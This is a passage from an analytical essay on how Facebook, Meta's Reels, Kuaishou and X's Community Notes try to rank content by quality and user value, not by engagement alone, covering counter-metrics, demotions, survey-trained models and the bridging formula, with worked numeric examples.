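With this penalty, a post at the line gets a reach of 100, the same as a harmless one. But a post halfway there gets 112.5, so creators still gain by being fairly provocative. If the penalty instead grows until it removes all reach at the line, reach is 100(1 + x)(1 − x), where x runs from 0 for a harmless post to 1 at the line, and it falls as x rises. Facebook therefore needs to measure how provocative a post is across the whole range, which is harder than catching the worst posts.

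### Averages and extremes

In 2020 Facebook compared posts' reach with users' answers about whether the posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Cunningham and colleagues quote the internal finding that "bad" answers were more common than average, and "good" answers less common, among posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 to 2 percent. A 2019 analysis using Facebook's own quality classifications found that posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to be low quality. That result bears more directly on ranking, because the system selects for predicted engagement.

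Cristos Goodrow wrote in his 2021 post for YouTube that the company had seen no evidence that borderline content is "on average more engaging" than other content. This can be true even if borderline videos make up most of the top of the ranking. Suppose 500 of 10,000 videos are borderline. Engagement with the ordinary videos is normally distributed with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. The borderline videos have a lower mean, 4.5, but a standard deviation of 2, because a few are very popular and many get no attention. About 13 ordinary videos and 20 borderline ones score above 8, so borderline videos make up about 60% of the top 33 despite being only 5% of the collection.

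The two companies also made different comparisons. Zuckerberg compared posts of the same kind by how close they came to breaking Facebook's rules, while Goodrow compared borderline videos with everything else on YouTube, including music. A suggestive photo may get more engagement than other photos but less than a hit song.

But Facebook's finding about high-reach posts covers only part of the tail, because a post can top a few hundred people's feeds without reaching a large audience. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* notes that different people seldom see the same content, and that the 20 most-viewed domains made up about 0.3% of US feed views in the first quarter of 2026.

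### What the counter-metrics measure

Facebook's oldest counter-metrics deal with links that disappoint people after they click. Clickbait classifiers detect misleading or manipulative headlines. According to Poynter (2017), Facebook also began in May 2017 to penalize links to pages with little substance and disruptive, shocking or malicious ads. Sites full of such pages are known as ad farms. A model that predicts clicks can't detect these pages because the harm comes after the click, so Facebook had to examine the pages themselves.

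Facebook's *People, Publishers, the Community* (2019) describes the idea behind click-gap, a measure of whether a website gets far more traffic from Facebook than its place in the web's network of links would suggest. Suppose two sites each get a million clicks a month from Facebook, but thousands of other sites link to one and only a dozen link to the other. The second has probably found a way to do well on Facebook without being valued much elsewhere. Click-gap is a fairly direct test for Goodhart's law because it compares success on Facebook's metric with success somewhere that Facebook's ranking doesn't control. It could also penalize a good local newspaper that few other sites link to.

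Some outside evidence suggests that links are a useful sign of quality. *The Integrity Institute's Analysis of Facebook's Widely Viewed Content Report* (Allen, 2022) scored the sources of Facebook's most-viewed posts and links with PageRank, the method Google first used to rank websites by who links to them. A post or link failed the paper's basic checks if its source was anonymous, copied its content, spread it through a spam network or broke Facebook's rules. Posts and links whose sources scored 0 to 2 failed 87% of the time, while those whose sources scored 3 or more passed 93% of the time. The lists of most-viewed content are short, and the checks concern where a post came from, so a copied post would fail even if everyone enjoyed it.

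Facebook also scored news publishers. Cunningham and colleagues describe a broad-trust score that measured the diversity of the people engaging with a publisher. Another score, "news ecosystem quality", used signals about the quality of a publisher's journalism. Scores like these can distinguish a newspaper from a hoax site, but they don't account for differences in quality between articles from the same newspaper.

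Two other measures depend on the viewer, so a post about a school board election might score well for a parent and badly for a tourist. Facebook said in 2019 that it would ask some people whether posts were worth their time, and it trained models to predict the answers. It also built a model to predict dislike, using what it called lightweight negative feedback, such as a click on the X in the corner of a post.

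### How they change the ranking

Facebook has not published its full formula. A simplified version that fits the public descriptions is

score = (w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ + a·s − b·d) × m

The first terms are the weighted engagement predictions. *s* is the chance that this viewer would call the post worth their time, and *d* is the chance that they would dislike it. The multiplier *m* is 1 for most posts and lower for those Facebook demotes, for example because of a clickbait or click-gap score. Meta's *Types of Content We Demote* says that the strength of a demotion may depend on how confident the system is and how often the poster has broken the rules before. In 2019 Facebook also applied stricter demotions for a set period to publishers who kept posting low-quality material.

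The weights matter as much as the measures do. In the earlier example, the attack on a local politician earned 705 points and the photo of a father home from the hospital earned 150. If Facebook halved the attack's score, the attack would still have more than twice as many points as the photo. Facebook would have to cut the score by about 79% to bring them level. If instead 90% of viewers would call the photo worth their time and 30% would say so of the attack, the weight *a* would have to exceed 925 points for the photo to score higher.

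### The holdout with fewer quality terms

Facebook tested these measures by giving a random group of users, the "minimal integrity holdout", a ranking with fewer of them. Turning off the clickbait and ad-farm terms made the biggest difference. After a month, people in the holdout were more active by most metrics, with about 0.4% more impressions (posts shown to them). After two years, they were less active than other users, according to a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

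The reversal probably happened because people learn from experience. A misleading headline gets a click today, but someone who has found junk behind such headlines for a year has less reason to open the app. The reversal shows that clicks on junk were a poor guide even to Facebook's own long-term interest. It doesn't prove that users with the full ranking valued their time more, since activity measures only what people do.

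Like other long holdouts, this one did not measure effects on publishers, so it probably understates the benefit of the quality terms. If Facebook had dropped those terms for everyone, publishers would have had more reason to produce clickbait.

In a typical launch test, these demotions would have looked like a small loss, as YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos did at first. On Facebook, the loss reversed sometime between one month and two years, so even a holdout of six to twelve months might have ended too soon.

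### Tests of predicted answers and dislikes

In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. This drop is more convincing than a rise in predicted answers would be, because it was measured independently of the survey. It is a little surprising, since people often say that misinformation was worth their time, but views could fall as long as the new prediction favored misinformation less than the comment and share predictions did.

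The dislike model did well on several measures at once. Facebook reported these changes in 2022, compared with a control group:

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| "Worth your time" | +3.3% |
| "Helps to understand political issues" | +3.9% |
| "Leads to useful political discussions" | +4.3% |
| Prevalence of viral inflammatory content | −8% to −10% |

The model was trained on people dismissing posts, while the first three outcomes came from survey questions, so the improvement isn't limited to what the model was trained to predict. This is some of the better evidence that a counter-metric brought the feed closer to what users value. However, Cunningham and colleagues don't give margins of error or a figure for retention. The results are also averages over the feed, so they don't show how much the posts with the highest engagement scores improved.

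Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. One way to get more information from such scarce dislikes is to add them up across everything an account posts and count those from a diverse set of users. When Facebook tried this, answers to "is this high quality" improved by more than 2%.

### "Bad for the world"

After finding that users disliked the effect of high-reach posts on the world, Facebook trained a model to predict which posts people would call "bad for the world" and demoted them. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that early tests reduced the visibility of objectionable posts but also reduced sessions, the number of times people opened Facebook. An internal summary called the results good except for the drop in sessions, "which motivated us to try a different approach".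 In the next version, Facebook demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. Facebook approved this version, which left more objectionable posts in people's feeds but did not reduce sessions or time spent.

This compromise may have been weakest at the top of the ranking. Suppose a very bad post scores 100, a mildly bad one 70 and an ordinary one 60. If Facebook halves only the worst post's score, that post drops to 50, below the ordinary one. If Facebook instead cuts both bad posts' scores by 20%, to 80 and 56, the mildly bad post falls below the ordinary one but the worst post stays first. Facebook's published results don't include the scores, so outsiders can't check whether this happened.

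The drop in sessions is hard to interpret because it might have reversed, as the losses from demoting clickbait did, or lasted, as can happen when a platform reduces sensitive material.

The question also doesn't quite measure user value, since someone might call a post about a massacre bad for the world and still be glad to have seen it. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the question because its answers agreed with other measures of misinformation. If so, Facebook could use the survey to demote misinformation while citing its users' opinions instead of its own.

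Facebook briefly made a stronger change after the November 2020 election. As false claims of fraud spread, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to the news-quality scores, which normally played a minor role. Mainstream outlets such as CNN and NPR became much more visible, and highly partisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats became less visible. Some employees asked to keep what they called the "nicer news feed", but Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, said Facebook had never planned to make the changes permanent.

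### What happened when the ranking went away

An experiment during the same election gives indirect evidence about the quality terms. Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, put some users on mostly chronological feeds for three months. Time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, while the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram.

If engagement ranking favors bad material, switching to a chronological feed should have helped. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the switch also removed the quality terms in the normal feed, and that this loss may have mattered more. People on Facebook probably saw more untrustworthy material in total, even though they used the site less. If views fell in line with time spent, the total was 0.8 × 1.7 = 1.36 times as high.

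The experiment can't separate the effect of the quality terms from that of the rest of the ranking. A chronological feed also favors accounts that post constantly, and some of those are untrustworthy. The emergency increase in the news-quality scores also came during the study, so the normal feed temporarily showed less untrustworthy content than usual. A fairer test would have had a third group, with engagement predictions and no quality terms. The minimal integrity holdout came closer to this, but its published results cover people's activity rather than the trustworthiness of what they saw.

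### Mistakes and manipulation

Zuckerberg admitted in his 2018 essay that Facebook's reviewers made the wrong decision in more than one case in ten, depending on the type of content. That figure concerns rule enforcement, not demotion, but classifiers trained on human labels can learn the mistakes in them. The leaked documents that Cameron and colleagues list include a 2021 warning that some demotions were less accurate than they should be, partly because the system relied on web addresses. Another document proposed ways to measure the "collateral damage" that demotions did to people's feeds.

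Accuracy had not obviously improved by 2025. The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* quotes Meta's report for the second quarter of that year, in which the company again put the error rate at around one in ten, this time for posts it removed.

People can also manipulate the signals. Cunningham and colleagues describe users who report or block posts to hurt a rival. Platforms respond by limiting how much any one person's reports count, or by giving users trust scores. Facebook faced a similar problem with "hate bait", its term for posts that follow the rules but attract many hateful comments. Rosen argued that if Facebook demoted pages for such comments, anyone could damage a page by posting abuse under it.

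Publishers had already learned to exploit engagement. In 2019 Facebook found that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for Christians, African Americans and Native Americans. They mainly copied posts that had already done well. An engagement model predicts that such copies will also do well, so Facebook needed a separate measure of originality to catch them.

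### The most-viewed posts

Since 2021 Facebook has published quarterly lists of its 20 most-viewed posts and links in the United States. Allen found that the share failing the basic checks rose from 65% to 85% during 2021. This was partly because Facebook stopped boosting health information from organizations such as UNICEF and started showing Instagram Reels, many of them from anonymous accounts.

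Facebook then tried to improve the quality of its most-viewed content. In *Widely Viewed Content Report, Third Quarter 2022*, Stepanov (2022) announced stronger demotion of viral engagement bait, better detection of posts with unrelated links, and a rule against showing several engagement-bait posts in a row. She reported that none of that quarter's top content broke Facebook's rules, though a publisher had taken down one item itself. In *Widely Viewed Content Report, 2022 Q3*, Allen found little change in the number of posts that failed the checks.

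Both findings can be right, because copying a joke from Reddit is not against the rules. But the 20th most-viewed link is harder to excuse. It used cloaking, in which a website shows visitors from Facebook a different page from the one everyone else sees. In September 2022, the last month of that quarter, Facebook removed its guideline on suspected cloaking sites because it had stopped demoting their links.

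Even a clean top 20 would prove little because, as Allen points out, Facebook could clean up those entries and leave the same problems at number 21. Allen recommends publishing a random sample of 10,000 views a week instead. That would represent what people typically see, though it would provide little information about the tail.

### Who can loosen a demotion

A counter-metric works only as long as executives accept its drawbacks. According to Roose and colleagues, policy staff limited the hate-bait demotion to groups after determining that applying it to pages would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Rosen denied that politics was the reason. A Facebook spokesman said the company never made a News Feed change solely because of its effect on time spent, which does not rule out time spent as one of several reasons.

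Executives can also make a demotion much cruder. Election Law Blog quotes a Wall Street Journal report that in late 2021 Zuckerberg and Meta's board chose the most drastic of several options and told staff to demote posts on "sensitive" topics as much as possible. Until then, Facebook had favored political and health posts that people found worth their time. Under the new policy, high-quality news outlets lost more views than less trusted ones, complaints about misinformation rose, and users disliked the result. Demoting a whole subject also reduces the reach of good reporting, because a post's subject is a poor guide to its quality.

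In March 2026 the Ghanaian site MyJoyOnline reprinted a BBC investigation in which a former Meta engineer said his team had worked on reducing borderline content until a senior vice-president ended the limits on posts that users were engaging with. He said the company wanted to keep up with TikTok, and that managers had blamed the decision on a fall in Meta's share price. Meta denied that it had deliberately amplified harmful content for money. The engineer is anonymous and the report doesn't date the decision, but Meta's records confirm that it stopped demoting borderline posts for everyone.

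### Meta's changes in 2025 and since

On January 7, 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking program in the United States. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* (2025) reported, based on sources and an internal document, that Meta also told its ranking teams to stop penalizing misinformation there. Meta's analyses had found that its classifiers could reduce the reach of hoaxes by more than 90%.

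The classifier predicted whether a fact-checker would rate a post false, using signals such as whether the page had shared false news before and whether commenters said they didn't believe the post. Facebook sent likely hoaxes to fact-checkers and demoted the ones they rated false. Until 2024 it also limited some posts while they waited for a verdict. When Meta ended the fact-checking program, it lost the American verdicts that the classifier was trained to predict, so it couldn't easily restore the old system.

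Joel Kaplan, a Meta executive, wrote in the January announcement that the company demoted too many posts that its systems only predicted might break the rules. Meta would drop most of these demotions and require more confidence for the rest. His concern was reasonable, given how many enforcement errors Meta made. But demotion is most useful in uncertain cases, because a post demoted by mistake loses some reach but stays online. Facebook gives up much of that advantage if it demotes posts only when it is nearly sure.

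Meta's *Content Distribution Guidelines* include a log of changes, which shows that the company had been dropping demotions for years:

| What Facebook demoted | Change | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Links to suspected cloaking sites | Demotion ended | September 2022 |
| Posts from broadly untrusted news publishers | Demotion ended | March 2023 |
| Borderline posts | Personalized ranking instead | October 2023 |
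| Misinformation, in the United States | Demotion ended | January 2025 |
| Ad farms | Guideline removed | July 2025 |
| Links with a high click-gap | Guideline removed | July 2025 |
| Posts with suspiciously fast spread | Guideline removed | July 2025 |
| Posts from repeat rule-breakers | Guideline removed | July 2025 |

(The January 2025 entry comes from Platformer, not the log.) Meta removed fourteen guidelines in July 2025. When it removed guidelines in earlier years, it often said that it no longer demoted the material, but it gave no reason for most of the July removals, so some of those demotions may continue under another name. Meta can also be late to log changes. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had not used its demotion for fake accounts since 2022.

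Zuckerberg's 2018 plan was to show everyone less borderline content by default, with a setting for those who wanted more. Meta has largely abandoned that plan by switching to personalized ranking, which makes borderline content less visible "for those who prefer not to see it". If Meta infers that preference from engagement, people who keep clicking on posts they later regret will keep getting them. Creators can also do well again with posts that come close to breaking the rules, as long as they find an audience that responds.

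These changes may not apply in the same way everywhere. In its report on the second half of 2025 for the European Union's disinformation code, Meta (2026) said it was still evaluating whether to adopt the January changes in the EU.

Meta has kept some quality rules and tightened others. Tubefilter (2026) reports on the company's action against spammy and unoriginal content on Facebook. It quotes Meta's claim that views of original Reels, and time spent watching them, roughly doubled in the second half of 2025. Like YouTube's 70% figure, this measures how much viewing changed for the content the company targeted. It doesn't show that viewers preferred the result, and it would also rise if people were watching more Reels of every kind.

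There is little public evidence yet of how the 2025 removals affected the feed. In its report for the second quarter of 2025, Meta said that nudity and graphic violence had become more common on Facebook and Instagram, and that bullying had become more common on Facebook, but it attributed this largely to changes in how its reviewers labeled samples. If Meta has stopped demoting ad farms, Facebook's holdout suggests that activity would rise at first and that the losses might not appear until 2027.

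## Survey-trained ranking on Facebook Reels in 2025 and 2026

While Meta was dropping many of its demotion rules in 2025, it was also building surveys into the ranking of Reels, Facebook's short-video feed. Meta says on its engineering site that models trained only on signals such as likes and watch time tend to recommend videos that do well in the short term but don't match people's real interests. Its remedy is the User True Interest Survey (UTIS) model, which predicts whether a viewer would say that a video matches their interests.

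### How the interest model works

Meta asks viewers in randomly chosen sessions one question about a video they have just seen: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" They answer on a scale from 1 to 5, and Meta collects thousands of answers a day. Its research had found that a match depends on sound, production style, mood and the viewer's motivation as well as the topic, so a keen cook may still dislike a loud cooking video.

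Meta weights the survey answers to correct for uneven sampling and for people who don't respond. If occasional users did half of the viewing but gave only a fifth of the answers, each of their answers would count 2.5 times, and each answer from a frequent user 0.625 times. Weighting can correct only for differences that Meta records, so, as with YouTube's surveys, it would not correct for a tendency to answer mainly after loving a video.

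A few thousand survey answers a day are too few to train a model as large as the one that ranks Reels, so Meta trains a small model that takes the large model's predictions of how each viewer will respond to each video as inputs. The small model also uses some new features describing the viewer and the video, and learns which combinations of inputs go with high survey answers. Meta first converts the five-point answers to yes or no, which loses some detail but also removes some noise.

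This uses scarce survey answers efficiently, but the survey model then depends heavily on engagement predictions. If a satisfying video and a regrettable one have the same predicted likes, shares and watch time, the model's scores for them can differ only because of the additional features.

Meta uses the predictions in both the final ranking and retrieval, the earlier stage that gathers candidates. In the final ranking, Meta adds the UTIS score to the formula's other inputs, which modestly boosts videos with high predicted interest and demotes those with low predicted interest. In retrieval, Meta uses the predictions to revise its profile of each person's interests and to find videos that fit. It also trains some retrieval models to imitate UTIS.

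Retrieval matters because the final stage can only reorder the videos it receives. In the model by Besbes and colleagues, a platform that never showed niche items never learned which users would love them, and adding a survey term to the final ranking formula would not have helped. Using UTIS at both stages compounds its errors, because a video it overrates is more likely to become a candidate and then also gets a boost in the final ranking.

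### Results for the interest model

Meta compared UTIS with the rule it had previously used to infer people's interests. Precision, the share of videos labeled as matches that viewers agreed were matches, rose from 48.3% to 63.2%. Recall, the share of matching videos that were labeled as matches, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%. Accuracy, the share of videos labeled correctly, rose from 59.5% to 71.5%.

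Together, these figures reveal how often videos matched people's interests in the first place. If *P* is the share of videos that match, the share labeled wrongly is

errors = P × [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision)/precision]

Meta's old rule mislabeled 40.5% of videos, which implies that *P*, the share of videos that match, is about 39%. The figures for UTIS give the same share. Out of 1,000 videos, about 393 would match. The old rule would find 178 of them and wrongly include 191 others, while UTIS would find 260 and wrongly include 151. UTIS is clearly better, but the old rule was easy to beat, since a rule that labeled every video a mismatch would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rule.

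Meta then tested UTIS on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Facebook's content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta says retention also improved, but its post doesn't include a figure for retention, the length of the test, or margins of error for the other results.

The ratings came from viewers, so they are better evidence than predicted ratings would be. But they don't independently show that user value improved, because Meta trained the system on the same question. Matching someone's interests can also be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues point out that diet videos may be fine for most people but not for someone with an eating disorder. That person might truthfully say the videos match their interests a great deal.

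Engagement rose on Reels, whereas demoting tabloid-style videos on YouTube and clickbait on Facebook reduced it at first. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from replacing generic popular videos with niche ones that suited the viewer better, which is what Meta reports. That would be a benefit, but it is different from fixing the problem of the most engaging videos being the worst.

### A question about coming back

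In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested another question. They asked people how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this", with five answers from "very unlikely" to "very likely". All the researchers work at Meta, but they don't name the platform. It may be Facebook again, because one of their comparison questions is the UTIS question, word for word.

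The surveys ran in 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025. Separate samples answered the question about returning (63,708 answers), the question about interests (58,872), and a third question, "Was this video worth your time?" (76,263). The surveys appeared at random, even after videos that people had skipped.

Bakhshi and colleagues then checked whether the answers helped predict who would come back the next day, defined as watching more than a minimal number of recommended videos. Their baseline model already used each person's activity that day and over 28 days, their response to the video, and details such as age group. The table also gives the AUC, which is the chance that the model ranks a random person who returned above a random person who didn't (random guessing gives 0.5).

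| Information used | Accuracy, everyone | AUC, everyone | AUC, users with little history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no survey | 78.0% | 0.830 | 0.630 |
| Plus likelihood of returning | 83.0% | 0.860 | 0.700 |
| Plus "worth your time" | 78.0% | 0.828 | 0.632 |
| Plus match with interests | 78.2% | 0.838 | 0.635 |

Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference. For people with little recorded history, a "very likely" answer raised the predicted chance of return by 8.3 percentage points, more than a like, share or comment did. The paper gives a single baseline for all three questions, although each went to a separate sample, so differences between the samples may explain part of the gap.

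### The boost and demotion rule

To use the question in ranking, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model to estimate *p*, the probability that a viewer would answer "likely" or "very likely". They left neutral answers out of the training data because including them made the model less accurate. The platform then adjusts each video's ordinary ranking score:

final score = base score + boost − demotion

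boost = α if p > 0.76, otherwise 0

demotion = β × (0.38 − p) if p < 0.38, otherwise 0

Here α is positive and β lies between 0 and 1. Meta has not published either weight, so the following example uses invented weights (α = 0.04 and β = 0.5), videos and scores.

| Video | Base score | *p* | Adjustment | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity prank | 1.00 | 0.30 | −0.5 × 0.08 = −0.04 | 0.96 |
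| News clip | 0.97 | 0.60 | None | 0.97 |
| Guitar lesson | 0.95 | 0.80 | +0.04 | 0.99 |

The adjustments reverse the order, so the guitar lesson comes first and the prank last. But suppose a fourth video has a base score of 1.30 and a *p* of only 0.05. It loses 0.5 × 0.33 = 0.165 and still ranks first, with 1.135. Since β is below 1, no video can lose as much as 0.38. The effect of that limit depends on the range of base scores, which Meta also hasn't published. If the range is wide, the rule reorders videos with similar base scores but leaves the most engaging ones where they were.

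A video with a *p* of 0.77 gets the same boost as one with 0.99. This is a useful safeguard because the highest predictions are the most likely to be overestimates, and the boost doesn't favor them.

Bakhshi and colleagues chose the thresholds so that 80% of the boosts and 60% of the demotions would be correct. That makes 40% of demotions mistakes, though a video scoring just below 0.38 is barely demoted.

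The prediction model may also perform poorly at the top of the ranking. It is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability. Raising one input while holding the others fixed always moves the prediction in the same direction. In the invented example of 10,000 posts, value rises with engagement up to a score of 10 and then collapses. A logistic regression could not learn this pattern from engagement alone and would need another input that identified the bad posts. Meta's model includes signs of negative feedback, which should help if people complain about the posts they regret.

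### What changed in 14 days

Bakhshi and colleagues tested the rule in a live experiment lasting 14 days. They reported these changes, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Outcome | Change | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030 | 0.004 to 0.056 |
| Communication between users | +0.052 | 0.013 to 0.091 |
| Rate of likes | +0.169 | 0.069 to 0.269 |
| Rate of skips | −0.188 | −0.273 to −0.103 |
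| Content that users reported | −1.36 | −1.47 to −1.25 |
| Negative feedback of all kinds | −1.527 | −1.622 to −1.432 |
| Clicks on "not interested" | −2.6 | −3.9 to −1.3 |
| Reports relative to likes | −0.825 | −0.900 to −0.750 |

The paper labels the changes as percentages in the column heading but as percentage-point differences in the caption. Percentages make more sense, because sessions per user is a count and can't change by percentage points. If so, people who would have opened the app 10,000 times opened it about three more times, though the true figure could be anywhere from 0.4 to 5.6.

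The drop in complaints is larger and more certain, and probably means people saw fewer videos they actively disliked. But the prediction model uses negative feedback as an input, so some of the drop may have come from avoiding videos that were likely to draw complaints, as Facebook's earlier dislike model did. The table also includes only statistically significant changes, so readers can't tell which other outcomes stayed the same.

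Meta had recently asked tens of thousands of people whether videos were worth their time. The paper includes no survey answers in its reported outcomes, so it doesn't show whether the new ranking changed their answers.

### User value or a forecast of retention

Of the three questions, "worth your time" comes closest to measuring user value. Bakhshi and colleagues treat its failure to predict next-day return as a shortcoming of the question, but next-day return could equally be the flawed measure. If people's judgments of a video barely affect whether they open the app the next day, then their return is weak evidence of what they valued.

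The question about returning has an advantage in this comparison because it asks people to forecast the behavior the researchers want to predict. People know things about their plans and habits that 28 days of data may not show. Someone about to go camping for a week might answer "unlikely" after an excellent video, and someone who opens the app in bed every night might answer "very likely" after a dull one. Both answers would improve the forecast, even though researchers could learn little about the video from them.

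Meta tested the wording in interviews with eight people, who clearly distinguished a video being good from wanting to come back for more like it. Bakhshi and colleagues present this as evidence that people understood the question, but it also means that they did not take it as a question about whether the video was good.

Meta argues that ranking by intended return serves both users and the platform's growth, which Bakhshi and colleagues call a "natural alignment". People's answers about returning correlated at 0.63 with "worth your time" and 0.58 with interest match, and in the live test complaints fell while sessions rose. The argument has some merit. Saying that one wants to come back for more is a more considered judgment than a click, and a person who regrets an hour of celebrity pranks can answer "unlikely". Facebook's long holdout also suggested that junk eventually drives people away.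 In practice, executives are less likely to weaken a survey that helps retention, whereas Facebook's executives weakened the demotion of "bad for the world" posts when it reduced sessions.

Even with a correlation of 0.63, ranking by intended return and ranking by "worth your time" can favor quite different videos. Suppose a platform could predict every answer perfectly and the answers followed a joint normal distribution. Choosing the top 1% of videos by intended return would raise "worth your time" answers by about 1.7 standard deviations, compared with 2.7 if the platform chose by "worth your time" directly. For topics such as celebrities, technology and fashion, the correlation averaged only 0.51, which would reduce the gain to about 1.4 standard deviations. These correlations compare people's average answers within a topic, so they may be lower for single videos. They also may not hold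 among the videos with the highest predictions, which a platform is most likely to select.

Next-day return is a doubtful standard even for a company that cares only about retention. YouTube might never have launched its demotion of tabloid-style videos if it had judged the change by what people did the next day, because the benefits appeared only later. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe also said that whether a survey model tracks retention depends on how the platform defines retention and over what period.

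Meta's results give another reason not to choose survey questions by how well they forecast next-day return. Interest match did not significantly improve that forecast, yet Meta says that retention rose when it ranked Reels by predicted interest match. These findings can both be true, because one answer about one video may do little to predict whether someone returns the next day, while choosing hundreds of videos better gradually makes the app more appealing. "Worth your time" may have failed the forecasting test for the same reason.

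Bakhshi and colleagues became more cautious between versions of their paper. In the October 2025 preprint, they wrote that surveys like theirs were a step toward AI systems that fit users' "long-term interests and values". In the version published in May 2026, they changed this to "stated interests and values" and added that the results "do not by themselves establish longer-run user value effects". The title still includes "Long-Term User Value". A checklist at the end refers readers to the discussion section for the risk of optimizing for retention at the expense of well-being, but that section doesn't mention well-being.

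A better test would train the ranking on one question and judge it by another. Meta could rank by intended return for some users, then ask them and a control group whether the videos they saw were worth their time. Facebook's dislike model, which learned from dismissals rather than survey answers, passed a test of this kind.

### Kuaishou's satisfaction question

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, January 2026) describes a similar effort. It doesn't name the "short-video platform" involved, but nearly all the researchers work at Kuaishou, one of China's largest. The platform asks, "Are you satisfied with this video?" and users can answer "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain". This is closer to user value than a question about returning, but it captures how people feel while watching, not what they think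 later. The question appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so it misses videos that people skip at once.

Kuaishou shows its survey question on about 0.5% of video views, and people respond less than 2% of the time, so it gets fewer than one answer per 10,000 views. If the ranking model learned from these answers and ordinary clicks together, the clicks would far outweigh the answers. Li and colleagues therefore gave the answers their own small part of the network. They then used a variant of direct preference optimization, a method for fitting language models to human preferences, to push the main model toward videos that people call satisfying. When they pushed beyond a certain point, the ranking got worse even at matching the survey answers. Meta adds a separate survey score whose weight engineers can adjust, whereas Kuaishou uses the survey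 to change the main model itself.

Li and colleagues tested the system for seven days on 5.1% of traffic in two parts of the app. "Satisfied" answers rose by 0.93% in one and 0.53% in the other, while "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.65% and 1.13%, respectively. Watch time rose by about half a percent in both. As with UTIS, satisfaction was measured with the same question used to train the system.

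Seven days of increased watch time and time in the app can't show "sustained user value rather than short-term behavioral optimization", as Li and colleagues argue they do. Their retention measure rose by only about 0.04%. *SWIM* (2026) reports another seven-day Kuaishou experiment, of nearly the same size and on the company's main feed, in which the same measure rose by 0.048%. The confidence interval ran from 0.01% to 0.09%, which suggests how uncertain a gain this small is. That experiment changed how the system chooses among whole lists of videos, and it raised time in the app by 0.35%, about as much as the questionnaire did. Gains of this size are therefore weak evidence that a survey has brought a ranking closer to what people value.

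A July 2026 follow-up from Kuaishou comes closer to an independent check. In *Uncertainty as Remedy*, Shao, He and colleagues (2026) trained a ranking model to give more weight to videos on which behavioral signals disagree, such as one with a long predicted watch time but little chance of a like. The method needs no survey answers, so when they added it to a system that learned only from behavior, they could use the questionnaire purely as a test. They report that the new ranking agreed better with viewers' answers.

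## Community Notes on X and the selection of notes by cross-party agreement

A viewer who believes a false claim may give a high survey rating to the video that makes it. X's Community Notes program deals with misleading posts in another way. Volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The program is the best-known use of this approach, called bridging-based ranking.

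Twitter, as X was then called, began the program in January 2021 as a pilot named Birdwatch. It showed notes to all American users from October 2022 and expanded the program worldwide that December. By March 2025 contributors had written 1.9 million notes and rated them 135 million times, according to *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026). New contributors can only rate notes. They earn the right to write them by building up a record of ratings that match the system's eventual verdicts.

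### The rating formula

Contributors rate a note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, which the system counts as 1, 0.5 and 0. In the pilot's first year, a note passed if at least 84% of its raters called it helpful. One political camp could meet that standard alone if few people from the other camp rated the note. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, explain the algorithm that replaced this rule on February 28, 2022. It predicts the rating that person *u* will give note *n*:

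predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is a general average for all ratings, iᵤ is the rater's leniency, and iₙ is the note's own helpfulness. The last term is the product of two viewpoint factors, one for the rater and one for the note. It raises the predicted rating when the factors have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs.

The system finds the factors that best fit the ratings, without any labels for who is on the left or the right, and these factors are largely political. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 95% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had a negative factor and 94.6% of notes on posts by Democratic members had a positive one. In all 13 countries they studied, the factor lined up with the main political divide, though in Japan and Brazil it also reflected attitudes toward elites.

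To find the values, the system minimizes the following sum over all ratings *r*:

Σ [(r − predicted rating)² + 0.15(μ² + iᵤ² + iₙ²) + 0.03(fᵤ² + fₙ²)]

The first part is the prediction error. The rest is a penalty on large values, which limits how much a few ratings can affect the estimates. The penalty on a note's helpfulness is five times the penalty on its viewpoint factor, so the system explains ratings by viewpoint as far as it can and attributes only the remainder to the note's helpfulness. In the 2022 version, X showed a note if iₙ was at least 0.40 and classed it as not helpful if iₙ was −0.08 or lower. Other notes stayed hidden while X collected more ratings.

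### Two notes compared

An invented example shows which term in the model accounts for the votes. Suppose the general average is 0.2, no rater is unusually lenient or strict, and the raters' viewpoint factors are −1 in one camp and +1 in the other. The real system estimates all these values together. Twenty people rate each of two notes. For Note A, 17 raters come from the first camp and all call it Helpful, while three come from the second and all call it Not Helpful. For Note B, ten raters come from each camp, and seven of each ten call it Helpful.

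| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings | 17 of 20 (85%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Result under the 84% rule | Shown | Not shown |
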